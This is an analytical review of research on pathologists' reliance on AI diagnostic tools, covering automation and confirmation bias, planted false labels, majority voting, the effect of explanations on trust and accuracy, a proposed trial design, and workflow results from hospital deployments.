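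Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI (0.03 less for each point on a five-point confidence scale), while those more confident in their assisted estimates relied more on it (0.08 more per point). The team suggests that feeling reassured by the AI may lead people to align with it. It is just as likely that aligning with the AI made people more confident, since they rated their confidence after entering the estimate, and matching the AI's answer gave them a reason to feel sure of their own.

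Studies with discrete diagnoses show a similar effect of experience. In Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' French study of larynx biopsies, pathologists missed cancers that the AI had also missed. Two less experienced readers accepted predictions of normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia on slides with invasive cancer. One head and neck specialist accepted a prediction of high-grade dysplasia, which is a less dangerous error, and another rejected a prediction of low-grade dysplasia but chose high-grade dysplasia instead of cancer. These are only a handful of readings, but they suggest that expertise makes errors less serious more than it prevents them.

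*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a larger experiment in radiology, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how readers respond to advice that they think comes from a machine. The size of the drop may differ in pathology, but pathologists are probably susceptible too.

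### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

In their 2025 conference paper on the same 28 people, Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias. They took the cases in which the participant's first and final estimates were both more than five points off, and split them by whether the AI's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate. Where it was, they kept only cases in which the AI was also more than five points off and the participant and the AI had erred in the same direction.

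| | AI close to the first estimate | AI far from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The team concludes that AI triggers confirmation bias, because participants gave more weight to the AI when it agreed with their mistake. The direction of the difference is consistent with this, but the weights are imprecise. When the AI's figure and the first estimate are close together, a regression can hardly separate their effects on the final answer. The weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, which is about the size of the difference between 0.60 and 0.43.

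The difference in confidence is easier to interpret and makes sense. If two observers make unrelated mistakes, their agreement is good evidence that both are right, so a pathologist should feel surer when the AI agrees with her. But their mistakes may be related, for example if large tumour cells lead both to overestimate the tumour's share, and she can't tell from the screen whether they are.

Time pressure seemed to weaken the link between how close the AI's advice was to participants' own judgment and how much they agreed with it. Rosbach and colleagues had expected it to strengthen the link. They suggest that hurried participants relied on the AI whether or not its advice matched their own judgment, so automation bias outweighed confirmation bias. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't test it.

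All three analyses are limited to one task on cropped images. A pathologist estimating tumour cells for a real test also chooses which part of the slide to assess, knows the patient's history and can look at other slides from the case. She might rely less on the AI with that extra information, or more, because a percentage for a whole slide is much harder to check than one for a small patch with dots on the cells.

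### False labels on mitotic figures

Researchers can plant mistakes rather than wait for a model to make them. In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) asked ten experts to mark mitotic figures in 21 skin tumours from dogs, first without help and then, two weeks later, by correcting a set of labels. The team had removed 149 real mitotic figures from the labels, a fifth of the total, and added 149 false ones. The experts knew that the labels were computer-generated but not that the team had altered them.

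The table shows how often experts ultimately marked these cells as mitotic figures. The team used a model's scores to sort the cells by difficulty.

| Cells | Marked without labels | Marked with the altered labels |
|---|---|---|
| False figures, easy to recognise as false | 14% | 71% |
| False figures, medium | 17% | 77% |
| False figures, hard to recognise as false | 26% | 84% |
| Real figures with the label removed, hard to spot | 26% | 18% |
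| Real figures with the label removed, medium | 43% | 26% |
| Real figures with the label removed, easy to spot | 66% | 41% |

The experts kept most of the false labels, including most of those that should have been easy to reject. They also made omission errors, overlooking real mitotic figures that they would have found without any labels. The share of the easiest real figures that they marked fell from about two-thirds to about two-fifths.

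These effects are far larger than the 7% in the Rosbach experiment, partly because the denominator here contains only wrong labels. Keeping a false label also took no action, whereas marking the same cell in the first round took a click. Experts preparing a dataset may also take less care than pathologists reporting on a patient.

The experts still agreed better with the reference when they had the labels, scoring 0.70 instead of 0.43 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But most of the labels were reference labels. If the score is the number of matching labels divided by all the labels in either set, accepting every label unchanged would have scored about 0.67, so the experts' own corrections would have added very little to the score.

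The same experts did much better on a task with cells that are easy to tell apart. When the team mislabelled some cells in lung samples from horses, the experts corrected 78% of the wrong labels, compared with the 86% of cells they had classified correctly without labels. How well people catch wrong advice therefore depends on whether they can recognise the right answer.

Kiani and colleagues found the same pattern in their liver cancer study. On the hardest cases, pathologists were right 76% of the time without AI, 95% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. On the easier cases, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. Cases that the AI gets wrong are probably harder for pathologists too, so some of the drop would have happened without any advice. But pathologists appear to rely on the AI most in the cases they are least able to check, which are also the cases where correct advice helps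 them most.

### Rare errors and the right denominator

Pathologists have few chances to follow wrong advice when the tool is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover study in which eight pathologists read lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those readings and was correct in 26.

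In 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist was also wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it. The rate of negative consultations is therefore 12 in 5,264, or 0.2%, counted in the same way as Rosbach and colleagues' 7%. In another 477 readings, the pathologist was wrong without AI and right with it, so the overall balance strongly favours AI.

Pathologists gave up a correct answer after wrong AI advice in 12 readings. The AI was wrong and the pathologist was right without it in at most 39 readings: these 12, up to 26 in which the pathologist stayed correct, and one other. Pathologists therefore gave up their correct answer in at least 31% of such readings. This is a rough estimate because it rests on 12 cases, a few of which may be ordinary changes of mind between two readings. It still suggests that a better tool reduces the harm mainly by being wrong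 less often, and may do little to help pathologists notice its errors.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, built this denominator into their measures. They used two:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

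Thirty-two doctors and medical students from ten American centres looked for mitotic figures in 48 images of meningioma, a brain tumour, first without AI and then with it about three months later. A special stain helped the team set the reference answers. Three participants hardly switched the AI on, and the reliance analysis covers 25 of the other 29.

Relative AI reliance averaged 0.78 and relative self-reliance 0.74, meaning that participants accepted about four in five useful corrections and abandoned about one in four of their own correct judgements when the AI was wrong. That last rate is close to the lung study's, although the tasks have little in common.

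This happened despite several safeguards. Participants saw a highlighted message to rely on their own judgement, and they could switch the AI's marks off or change its sensitivity. Right-clicking a mark opened a card with a heatmap, confidence scores and similar cells. Participants opened the card for about 15% of the marks and kept it open for four seconds on average, and 14 of the 29 never opened one. Eight of the 29 kept the AI off most of the time and switched it on briefly for each image. This resembles cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think before they see the advice, though nobody had asked them to do it.

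### Letting three pathologists vote

Gu and colleagues proposed majority voting as a remedy. They drew random groups of three participants and counted a cell as a mitotic figure if at least two of the three had marked it with the AI's help. They repeated this 100 times for each group size up to 27.

| | One person with AI | Majority of three with AI | Majority of nine with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
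| Relative self-reliance | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Marked cells that were mitotic figures | 82% | 90% | 93% |

The share of correct judgements lost to wrong advice fell from about 26% with one person to 4% with three. Most of the benefit came from the first two extra people.

Voting works because different people follow different wrong advice. If each of three people independently gave up a correct judgement 26.5% of the time, at least two of them would do so in 3 × 0.265² × 0.735 + 0.265³ = 17% of cases. The reported 4% is much lower, probably because the group measure covers only cells that most of the group had judged correctly without AI, and those are likely to be easier. The improvement in self-reliance therefore overstates how much a vote would protect a pathologist on a cell that only she had judged correctly.

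The gain in precision, from 82% to 90%, is more straightforward. But the AI alone reached 96%, higher than any group of up to nine. Many of the false marks must have been the participants' own, so voting probably corrected ordinary disagreement as well as overreliance. After the first round, each participant received a report showing where their marks differed from the reference on the same images. They lost access to it after two weeks, but it may have helped them in the second round.

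The pathologists in the study never met or discussed a case; the team calculated the votes afterwards. Using three pathologists per image is a lot of work for a routine count. A vote also can't correct an error that most of the group accepts. Marzahl and colleagues' experts left in place 84% of the false figures that were hardest to recognise. If three people each accept such a label 84% of the time, independently, a majority accepts it 93% of the time, so a vote would do worse than one pathologist on the most convincing mistakes.

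## The claim that explanations raise trust but not accuracy

*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022) used a questionnaire to collect ratings of sample explanations. It didn't collect diagnoses, so it provides no evidence on whether explanations affect accuracy, even though its title sounds like a finding that explanations make pathologists trust AI more without making them more accurate.

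The samples all concerned a tool that counts Ki-67-stained nuclei. The project's code repository, Evans's *xai-in-digital-pathology*, lists seven samples. Two were heatmaps, one for a single cell and one for a whole region. One listed the most important features, and another showed typical positive and negative cells. Two used generated images to show how a cell would have to change for the model to classify it differently. The last marked low-confidence cells for review, which makes it a confidence cue. Respondents answered four questions about each sample, on how intelligible, informative and useful it was. The team mocked up the generated images with image-morphing software, so the ratings of those samples reflect people's reactions to such a display, not how well a working one performs.

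*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, reports that 70% of respondents agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. *Explainable AI*, a set of slides from Masaryk University, lists 25 respondents: 12 consultants, 6 researchers, 4 trainees and 3 technicians. The 70% is therefore 17 or 18 people, not all of them pathologists. The review describes the display as marking areas of high and low confidence, but this fits only one of the seven samples, so it is unclear which explanations the 70% had in mind.

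The claim that explanations do harm needs an argument like this:

1. Explanations raise pathologists' trust in an AI tool.
2. Explanations don't improve pathologists' diagnoses.
3. When trust grows and accuracy doesn't, pathologists become more likely to accept wrong advice.

If all three are true, turning on explanations makes a laboratory's pathologists more likely to follow the tool's mistakes. Plass and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Evans study, cite it for the narrower concern that ambiguous explanations can contribute to confirmation bias.

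### Do explanations raise trust?

Pathologists' ratings mostly support the claim that explanations raise trust. In most answers to Manz and colleagues in Augsburg, pathologists agreed that explanations improved trustworthiness, and the eight pathologists in Zhang and colleagues' study gave higher ratings once they saw more detail. But the pathologists in both studies had just looked at the explanations and could guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

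Evidence from other specialties is mixed. Of the seven medical imaging studies in the systematic review, four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. One of the studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust an AI tool if they found its results easier to understand. That is a correlation, and physicians who already like AI may rate it highly on both trust and ease of understanding.

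In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues measured trust at three points in an experiment with Canadian neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on MRI scans. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 5.3 at the start, 6.7 after the neurosurgeons saw how well the AI did on test cases, and 6.6 after they used its predictions and heatmaps on 25 scans. The performance figures raised trust, and using the tool, heatmaps included, added nothing on average. The ratings spread out, though (the standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 2.7), so some people gained trust while others lost it. The neurosurgeons didn't rate their trust between seeing the predictions and seeing the heatmaps, so the heatmaps could have raised trust if the predictions had lowered it by the same amount.

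People who have just seen an explanation often say they trust the AI more, but there is little evidence that this increase lasts through actual use.

### Do explanations leave diagnosis no better?

No published study seems to have tested whether pathologists diagnose tissue slides differently when they see the AI's result with an explanation than when they see the result alone. The reader studies that included explanations, such as the one in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, compared diagnoses made using the whole AI display with diagnoses made without AI.

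*Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* has the same limitation. Its tool shows pathologists the evidence behind a suggested tumour grade. Participants graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with the tool and 7 of 12 with a traditional interface, a difference that could be due to chance. In all three errors with the tool, the grade was too low. The team attributes these errors to over-reliance, because participants focused mainly on the evidence the tool reported and missed features it had failed to detect. Showing evidence carries this risk, but participants might have missed the same features if they had seen only the suggested grade.

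The nearest case is the glioma experiment, which used MRI scans rather than slides. Thirty-five neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, decided whether each of 25 tumours was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a grade II or III glioma. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing a heatmap. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 heatmap methods and used the one that best reflected the model's decisions. The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. Only the first gain was statistically significant (p = 0.35 for the second). The AI alone scored 88%.

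The heatmap led the neurosurgeons to change only 13 of 759 decisions, and 9 of those changes were correct. Even if all 13 had been correct, accuracy could not have risen by more than 1.7 percentage points. The order of events may partly explain why there were so few changes, because the neurosurgeons had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the heatmap. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the neurosurgeons may have been reluctant to change it again.

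Four experiments on other kinds of images made a similar comparison. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared radiologists who saw heatmaps on chest X-rays with those who saw only the AI's result. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* had 76 dermatologists tell melanomas from moles, with explanations that named skin features. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), oncologists and radiologists classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant while the display showed more information at each step.

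| Task | What the display added | AI result alone | Result with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading gliomas on MRI | Heatmap | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct |
| Age of pregnancy on ultrasound | Prototype images for comparison | Average error 15.7 days | Average error 14.3 days |
| Lung lesions on chest X-rays | Heatmap | 79.1% balanced accuracy | 83.8% |
| Melanoma, two groups of dermatologists | Named skin features | 77.8% and 84.0% balanced accuracy | 81.0% and 86.3% |
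| Breast images | Three successive additions | Used as the baseline | No change, then 7.3 and 6.8 points lower |

The gains for chest X-rays and melanoma and the losses for breast images were all statistically significant. The figures for the two groups of dermatologists come from the 2024 preprint. The final paper reports an overall gain of 2.8 points.

The chest X-ray result is the strongest evidence that explanations can help, because separate groups saw the two displays, which rules out practice as the cause of the difference. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain in balanced accuracy must have come from specificity, which works out at about 68% without the heatmap and 77% with it. The heatmap helped radiologists dismiss false alarms, probably by showing them where to look, as an outline does on a lymph-node slide. Many pathology tools already draw such an overlay, so a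 heatmap may add less there.

The breast results are the strongest evidence against explanations, but all participants went through the stages in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed. The design is very close to that of Rezaeian and colleagues' ultrasound experiment, and the two papers may describe the same participants, so I wouldn't count them as two separate results.

The sonographers' small gain wasn't significant, and some of them did worse with explanations than without.

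The claim that explanations don't improve diagnosis is too broad. They helped in two of the five experiments, and their effect varied from one experiment to another.

### Does extra trust make people accept errors?

Clinicians' reliance on AI doesn't always match their trust in it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep scoring, cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians voiced scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. Presumably, people can also come to trust a tool more without relying on it more.

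The argument also has an internal tension. If explanations made pathologists readier to accept everything a good tool suggested, accuracy should rise, because most of the suggestions would be right. In the glioma experiment, the neurosurgeons disagreed with the AI in 144 of 759 readings before they saw its prediction. The AI was right in 94 of these and the neurosurgeon in 50. After seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons switched to the AI's answer in 36 of the 94 and in 8 of the 50. The last two rows below are invented to show what two very different explanations would do.

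| | Right advice accepted (of 94) | Wrong advice accepted (of 50) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone, as observed | 36 (38%) | 8 (16%) | – |
| Explanation that makes all advice 10 points more persuasive | 45.4 (48%) | 13 (26%) | +0.6 points |
| Explanation that makes only wrong advice 10 points less persuasive | 36 (38%) | 3 (6%) | +0.7 points |

One of these explanations makes people much worse at rejecting wrong advice and the other makes them much better, yet both raise accuracy by nearly the same amount. The 0.8-point rise that Jin and colleagues measured is consistent with either. We therefore can't tell from average accuracy whether explanations make wrong advice easier or harder to reject.

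The AI was wrong in 89 readings. After seeing the heatmap, neurosurgeons corrected 3 answers that had matched the AI's mistake and abandoned 2 correct ones. These changes don't suggest harm or benefit, but all 89 readings came from three scans, and the team questions the reference label of one.

Other studies give some support to the worry about wrong advice. Jin and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept suggestions, whether or not they were correct. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations cut accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and the explanations didn't help clinicians notice the bias. That drop reflects the biased advice and the explanations together, so it doesn't measure harm from the explanations alone. Wagner and Schlippe (2026),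 in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% said it was important for AI to explain its diagnoses. Half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested, but the study didn't measure how many would have trusted the same diagnoses without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations were responsible. The tumour-cell experiment, with its 7% rate of negative consultations, lacked the same comparison.

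More trust can also help. General pathologists graded prostate biopsies better with Google's assistant, and a pathologist who dismisses a tool that is usually right will miss such gains. She may do better overall by following it more often, even if she also accepts more of its errors.

### The case for explanations when the AI is wrong

The best argument for explanations is that they are meant for cases where the AI is wrong, but studies have included few such cases. Manz and colleagues chose slides that the AI had graded well, and the AI in the breast study made no errors on the biopsies. In 576 of the 759 glioma readings (76%), the neurosurgeon and the AI were both right from the start, so there was no error for an explanation to correct. Averaging over all cases could easily hide a real benefit in those where the AI was wrong.

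Explanations can help in this way only if those for wrong results look different from those for right ones. The neurosurgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their own clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. In the four examples Jin and colleagues show, the heatmaps for two correct predictions scored 7.3 and 3.1, and those for two wrong ones scored 4.1 and 6.7. The scan whose heatmap scored 6.7 is the one with the doubtful label, so the AI may have been right about it. Even without that scan, the heatmap for a wrong prediction (4.1) scored higher than the heatmap for a correct one (3.1). Four examples chosen for illustration can't show how often this happens.

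The neurosurgeons complained that the heatmap showed locations but not which feature was there or why it mattered. One wondered whether a highlighted area was dead tissue and, if so, why a larger area of dead tissue wasn't highlighted. Named criteria might work better than a heatmap. If some glands in the borderline prostate core are labeled "poorly formed glands" and the pathologist thinks they are well formed but cut at a slant, she has a specific claim to reject.

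The melanoma explanations were of this type. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, used a display that named each feature and added "strong evidence" or "some evidence". The dermatologists advising on the design said heatmaps hid the lesion and forced them to switch between images. The sleep-scoring study also cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on prototypes. They also became more receptive to the AI's recommendations, which helps only when the recommendations are right.

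Named criteria aren't a guarantee, since the model in Zhang and colleagues' study gave specific, professional reasons for calling a benign growth cancer.

Another problem with this defence is that people tend to look at explanations when they already disagree with the AI. The neurosurgeons could say for each scan whether they wanted to see the heatmap, and they were more likely to want it after a disagreement. Twenty-three of the 35 wanted it for fewer than 30% of scans, and five never did. Gu and colleagues' participants seldom opened the explanation card either. An explanation shown only on request may therefore help a pathologist who has spotted a possible error, but one who has made the same mistake as the AI will seldom see it. In 39 of the 89 glioma readings where the AI was wrong, the neurosurgeon had given the same wrong answer before seeing the prediction.

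### A study that could decide it

The study would need pathologists, real slides, a tool that is sometimes wrong, and some readings done with the AI's result but no explanation. Prostate grading is a good task for it because pathologists can't easily check a grade by zooming in.

Suppose each pathologist first grades 200 biopsies without AI. At least four weeks later, she grades them again, 50 with each of the four displays below. The researchers rotate the displays so that a different quarter of the pathologists sees each biopsy with each display, and they vary the order of the displays.

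| Display at the second reading | What it is for |
|---|---|
| No AI | Measures how often pathologists change a grade anyway |
| AI grade and result overlay | Measures the effect of the result itself |
| The same, with a heatmap | Isolates the effect of the heatmap |
| The same, with named Gleason criteria | Isolates the effect of the criteria |

The result and the explanation should appear together, as they would in a laboratory, so that pathologists don't commit to an answer before seeing the explanation. No display should include a confidence cue, because its effect would mix with the explanation's. If the budget allows, a fifth display could show a sham heatmap that highlights all the tumour glands regardless of what the model used. If the sham changes trust and grades as much as the real heatmap does, pathologists are responding to the heatmap's appearance.

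The AI should be wrong on 10 of the 50 biopsies for each display. This 20% error rate is higher than a laboratory would want and may make pathologists suspicious, but a realistic rate would leave too few errors to study. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes a chest X-ray experiment in which a third of the AI's diagnoses were wrong. The researchers should choose biopsies that the tool really misgrades, some too high and some too low, so that each explanation is the one the tool produced for its mistake. If they invented the errors, they would have to invent the explanations too, and the study would test those inventions more than the method.

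A panel that hasn't seen the AI's output should set the reference grades, and the planted errors should be biopsies on which the panel agrees. In the radiology study *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), doubtful images and wrong labels accounted for half of the apparent over-reliance. The measured rate was 15.6% on 50 images with their original labels, 11.4% when the researchers counted only the 27 unambiguous images, and 7.8% when they also corrected the labels.

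The main outcome should be the share of wrong AI grades that pathologists accept on biopsies they had graded correctly without AI. The researchers should also report the share of correct AI grades that pathologists accept on biopsies they had misgraded. Other measures should include overall agreement with the panel, reading time and a trust rating after each display.

Such a study would need more pathologists than any of the slide experiments described so far. Gu and colleagues' participants gave up about 26% of their correct judgements when the AI was wrong. Detecting a fall in that share to 16%, with the usual 80% power, would take about 256 cases per display in which a pathologist is right without AI and the tool is wrong. If each pathologist is right without AI on 6 of the 10 biopsies that the tool misgrades, she supplies six such cases per display, so the study needs at least 43 pathologists.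 It would need more in practice, because answers from the same person or about the same biopsy are related. Each pathologist's workload would be manageable, at 400 readings compared with 480 in Google's grading study.

The argument against explanations would hold if they raised both trust and the share of wrong grades that pathologists accept, without improving agreement with the panel. Evidence that pathologists accepted fewer wrong grades and just as many right ones would refute it. The results may well differ between heatmaps and named criteria. Explanations might also change hardly any grades, as happened with the glioma heatmaps, and a rise in trust ratings would then matter much less.

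## Checking AI output in routine work

An explanation that helps pathologists reject wrong grades in an experiment will do little in a laboratory if nobody has time to read it. Martin Lindvall, who designs AI tools for pathologists, says in an article from Linköping University that users shouldn't spend as long checking the AI's conclusions as they would have spent doing the task without it. An explanation makes checking easier only if reading it takes less effort than looking at the tissue again.

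### When AI stops saving time

Suppose a pathologist needs 120 seconds to search a lymph-node slide without AI. With AI, she spends 10 seconds opening the result, 50 seconds on a quicker search of the slide and 4 seconds on each mark. The total is 60 seconds plus 4 for each mark, so AI saves time on slides with fewer than 15 marks. The table adds two variations. In one, she also spends five seconds reading an explanation of each mark. In the other, she searches the slide as thoroughly as she would without AI.

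| Marks on the slide | Quick search | Quick search, every explanation read | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 s | 60 s | 130 s |
| 3 | 72 s | 87 s | 142 s |
| 7 | 88 s | 123 s | 158 s |
| 15 | 120 s | 195 s | 190 s |

If a pathologist reads every explanation, a slide with seven marks already takes longer with AI than without it. Slides in the Utrecht lymph-node trial had about that many low-probability marks. In practice, pathologists open few explanations. At the rate in the majority-voting study (15% of marks, four seconds each), reading explanations would add only about four seconds to a slide with seven marks.

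In this example, AI never saves time when the pathologist does a full search, so the time saved on a tumour-free slide comes entirely from searching less. Drew, Lavelle and colleagues (2021) found in *More scanning, but not zooming, is associated with diagnostic accuracy* that accuracy on breast slides was associated with scanning more of the slide, but not with zooming in more. This is a reason for caution about shorter searches, although the correlation doesn't prove that they cause mistakes.

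Explanations can save more time when the check itself is slow. Suppose a pathologist needs 15 seconds to judge a group of doubtful prostate glands. A label such as "poorly formed glands" takes 3 seconds to read and might cut the judgement to 10 seconds by telling her what to look for, a net saving of 2 seconds. On a lymph-node mark that she can check in 4 seconds, the same label could save at most 1 second.

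An explanation that takes extra time may still be worth having if it prevents errors. Five seconds on each of 1,000 marks adds up to 83 minutes. That is worthwhile if it prevents one unnecessary operation, but a waste if the explanations hardly change any decisions, as happened with the glioma heatmaps.

### Tools designed for quick checks

*Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) describes a tool for finding colon cancer metastases in lymph nodes. The pathologist first sees an overview of the tissue and then goes through the areas the AI has marked as suspicious. If she sees no cancer in those areas, she treats the sample as cancer-free. She can also ignore the suggestions at any point and search all the tissue as usual. The six pathologists who evaluated the tool worked faster while maintaining quality.

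This is the extreme form of the quick search, because the pathologist may hardly look at unmarked tissue. Its safety depends on how rarely the tool misses a deposit and on whether she knows when to search for herself. Lindvall says that most users ignored the suggestions at first and used them more as they gained confidence. He considers the option to ignore them both a safety barrier and a way to build trust. But pathologists who gained confidence on slides where the tool works well would also trust it on a slide where it has missed a deposit, and an evaluation with six pathologists is unlikely to include many such slides.

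The tool in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* arranges its findings by diagnostic criterion. It suggests a grade for a meningioma, lists the eight criteria that may affect the grade, such as the mitotic count and dead tissue, and gives examples of each. The pathologist can click on an example to go to its place on the slide, then approve it, decline it or mark it as uncertain. The tool then updates the count and, if necessary, the grade.

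This layout helps the pathologist see which checks matter. A meningioma is grade 2 with 4 to 19 mitotic figures in ten microscope fields and grade 3 with 20 or more. If the tool has found 7, rejecting one or two won't change the grade, but if it has found 19, one more will raise it to grade 3. One participant with a count of 19 kept searching, found five more and chose grade 3.

The 12 participants who tested the AI tool xPath were two senior pathologists, two fellows and eight residents. They spent an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds per case with xPath, 1 minute 17 seconds more than with an ordinary viewer. They followed their usual routine and also checked the AI's evidence. They still rated the effort as much lower with xPath, although the reported average rating of 0.91 must be wrong because the scale starts at 1. They had less than an hour to learn the tool, so they might have become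 faster with practice.

The extra time didn't prevent the three over-reliance errors described earlier. One participant said, "I would forget that I should look at the entire case myself." Participants rated the list of criteria as the most helpful part of the display (6.5 out of 7). The AI's probability and confidence level were rated lowest, at 3.8 and 3.9, partly because the text was hard to read.

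*Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool the same group then built for finding mitotic figures. NaviPath draws boxes of three sizes, so a pathologist can click from a large area to a single microscope field and then to a single cell. A number on each box shows its priority, and sliders change the tool's sensitivity and the criteria it uses to choose areas.

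Fifteen participants, 13 of them residents, each assessed one scan of a dog's mammary tumour with NaviPath and a different scan without it.

| | Without AI | With NaviPath | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitotic figures found | 18% | 61% | 51% |
| Marked cells that were mitotic figures | 40% | 78% | 64% |
| Average time per scan | 10 min 27 s | 13 min 8 s | – |

The difference in time could be due to chance, and so could the participants' advantage over the AI alone. The improvement over unaided reading is very large, but the unaided readers did so badly that there was a lot of room to improve. They had to choose where to look on very large scans, and the areas they chose contained few mitotic figures. With NaviPath, they came across more than twice as many mitotic figures per minute. The tool reduced dragging and zooming, and they spent the time saved looking at more cells.

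For each marked cell, NaviPath also offered a card with a probability, a confidence level and a heatmap. Participants rated the card useful (5.9 out of 7) but said it took the most effort of any component. They usually judged a cell by glancing at its box and opened the card only when unsure. One participant "took it as confirmatory that my assessment was correct" rather than using it to look for errors. Four participants ignored the written descriptions of larger areas, and one of them found the priority numbers more straightforward.

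Gu and colleagues also mention an image-search tool by Cai and colleagues that retrieves similar tissue and lets the pathologist refine the results using concepts she defines, such as stroma (the connective tissue around the glands). For the borderline prostate core, she could search for glands like the doubtful ones and see how specialists had graded them. She could then check the AI's grade against human judgements instead of the AI's own reasons. Refining the search would help her discard images that match only in staining, but she could also keep adjusting it until the results agreed with her first impression.

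### AI in three English hospitals

Browning and colleagues studied Paige Prostate in routine work for about two years from June 2022. The study, led from Oxford, included 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them read with AI. Pathologists first worked without the AI to provide a baseline. Later, at two of the three hospitals, they completed a diagnosis, including any special stains and second opinions, and locked it before opening the AI's output. In the last phase, at all three hospitals, they could open the output at any time.

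In the locked phase, the AI and the pathologist chose the same grade group for 117 of 183 cancers at one hospital and 50 of 98 at the other. To resolve disagreements, the protocol required a stain or another pathologist's opinion in 142 of the 386 cases, and pathologists chose to review another 16. These reviews changed 21 reports, about one for every seven or eight reviews. The team judged that five of the changes could have affected treatment. The reviewing pathologist knew both the first pathologist's opinion and the AI's, as is usual in practice, so the review wasn't an independent check on either.

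To measure workflow, the team compared the last phase with the baseline. Requests for immunohistochemistry fell from 39% of cases to 24% at the largest hospital, and from 26% to 14% and from 40% to 21% at the other two. All three reductions were statistically significant after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses.

The time from a sample's arrival to the final report fell by about 30 hours at one hospital (95% confidence interval 19.5 to 40.7). It fell by about 29 hours at a second, but the numbers there were small and the difference could be due to chance. It didn't fall at the third, where two pathologists routinely report each case.

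Fewer stains explain more of the 30-hour saving than faster reading does. At the hospital with the clear saving, about 15 fewer cases in every 100 needed a stain. A stain usually takes one to three days, so this would save an average of 4 to 11 hours per case. Cases had between eight and nine slides on average, so reading each slide a minute faster would save less than ten minutes. The rest of the saving may come from pathologists finishing doubtful cases sooner, or from something unrelated to AI. The team reports no major changes in laboratory processes, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out smaller ones, such as a shorter queue.

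Browning and colleagues suggest that cutting a day from every case could save British patients 100,000 days of waiting. The estimate assumes other hospitals would match a saving that only one of the three clearly achieved.

Ordering fewer stains is a benefit only if pathologists didn't need the ones they skipped. At the largest site in the study, the share of cases with cancer was 76.2% without AI and 76.5% with it, which is reassuring. But each phase had about 300 cases, so a fall of several percentage points could have gone undetected.

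The team also cites a Dutch trial, CONFIDENT P (2025), which found a similar fall in stain requests, and Eloy and colleagues' Portuguese pilot, where reports came about 24 hours sooner. All three studies evaluated Paige's software, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other companies' tools.

### Waiting for results, and slides without any

At the hospital with the clear time saving, pathologists opened the AI directly from the laboratory information system, the software that tracks each case. Another hospital exported its scans overnight, and its pathologists opened the results from a separate worklist. At the third, pathologists used Paige's viewer to read slides and see the AI's output. The direct link to the laboratory information system may have contributed to the time saving, but the first hospital also had the most cases, and its pathologists had the most practice with AI.

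If a laboratory scans a biopsy in the morning but exports overnight, the pathologist has to read it without AI or leave it until the next day, however good the AI's marks are. Waiting a day to save a few minutes makes sense only if she wouldn't have reached the case sooner anyway.

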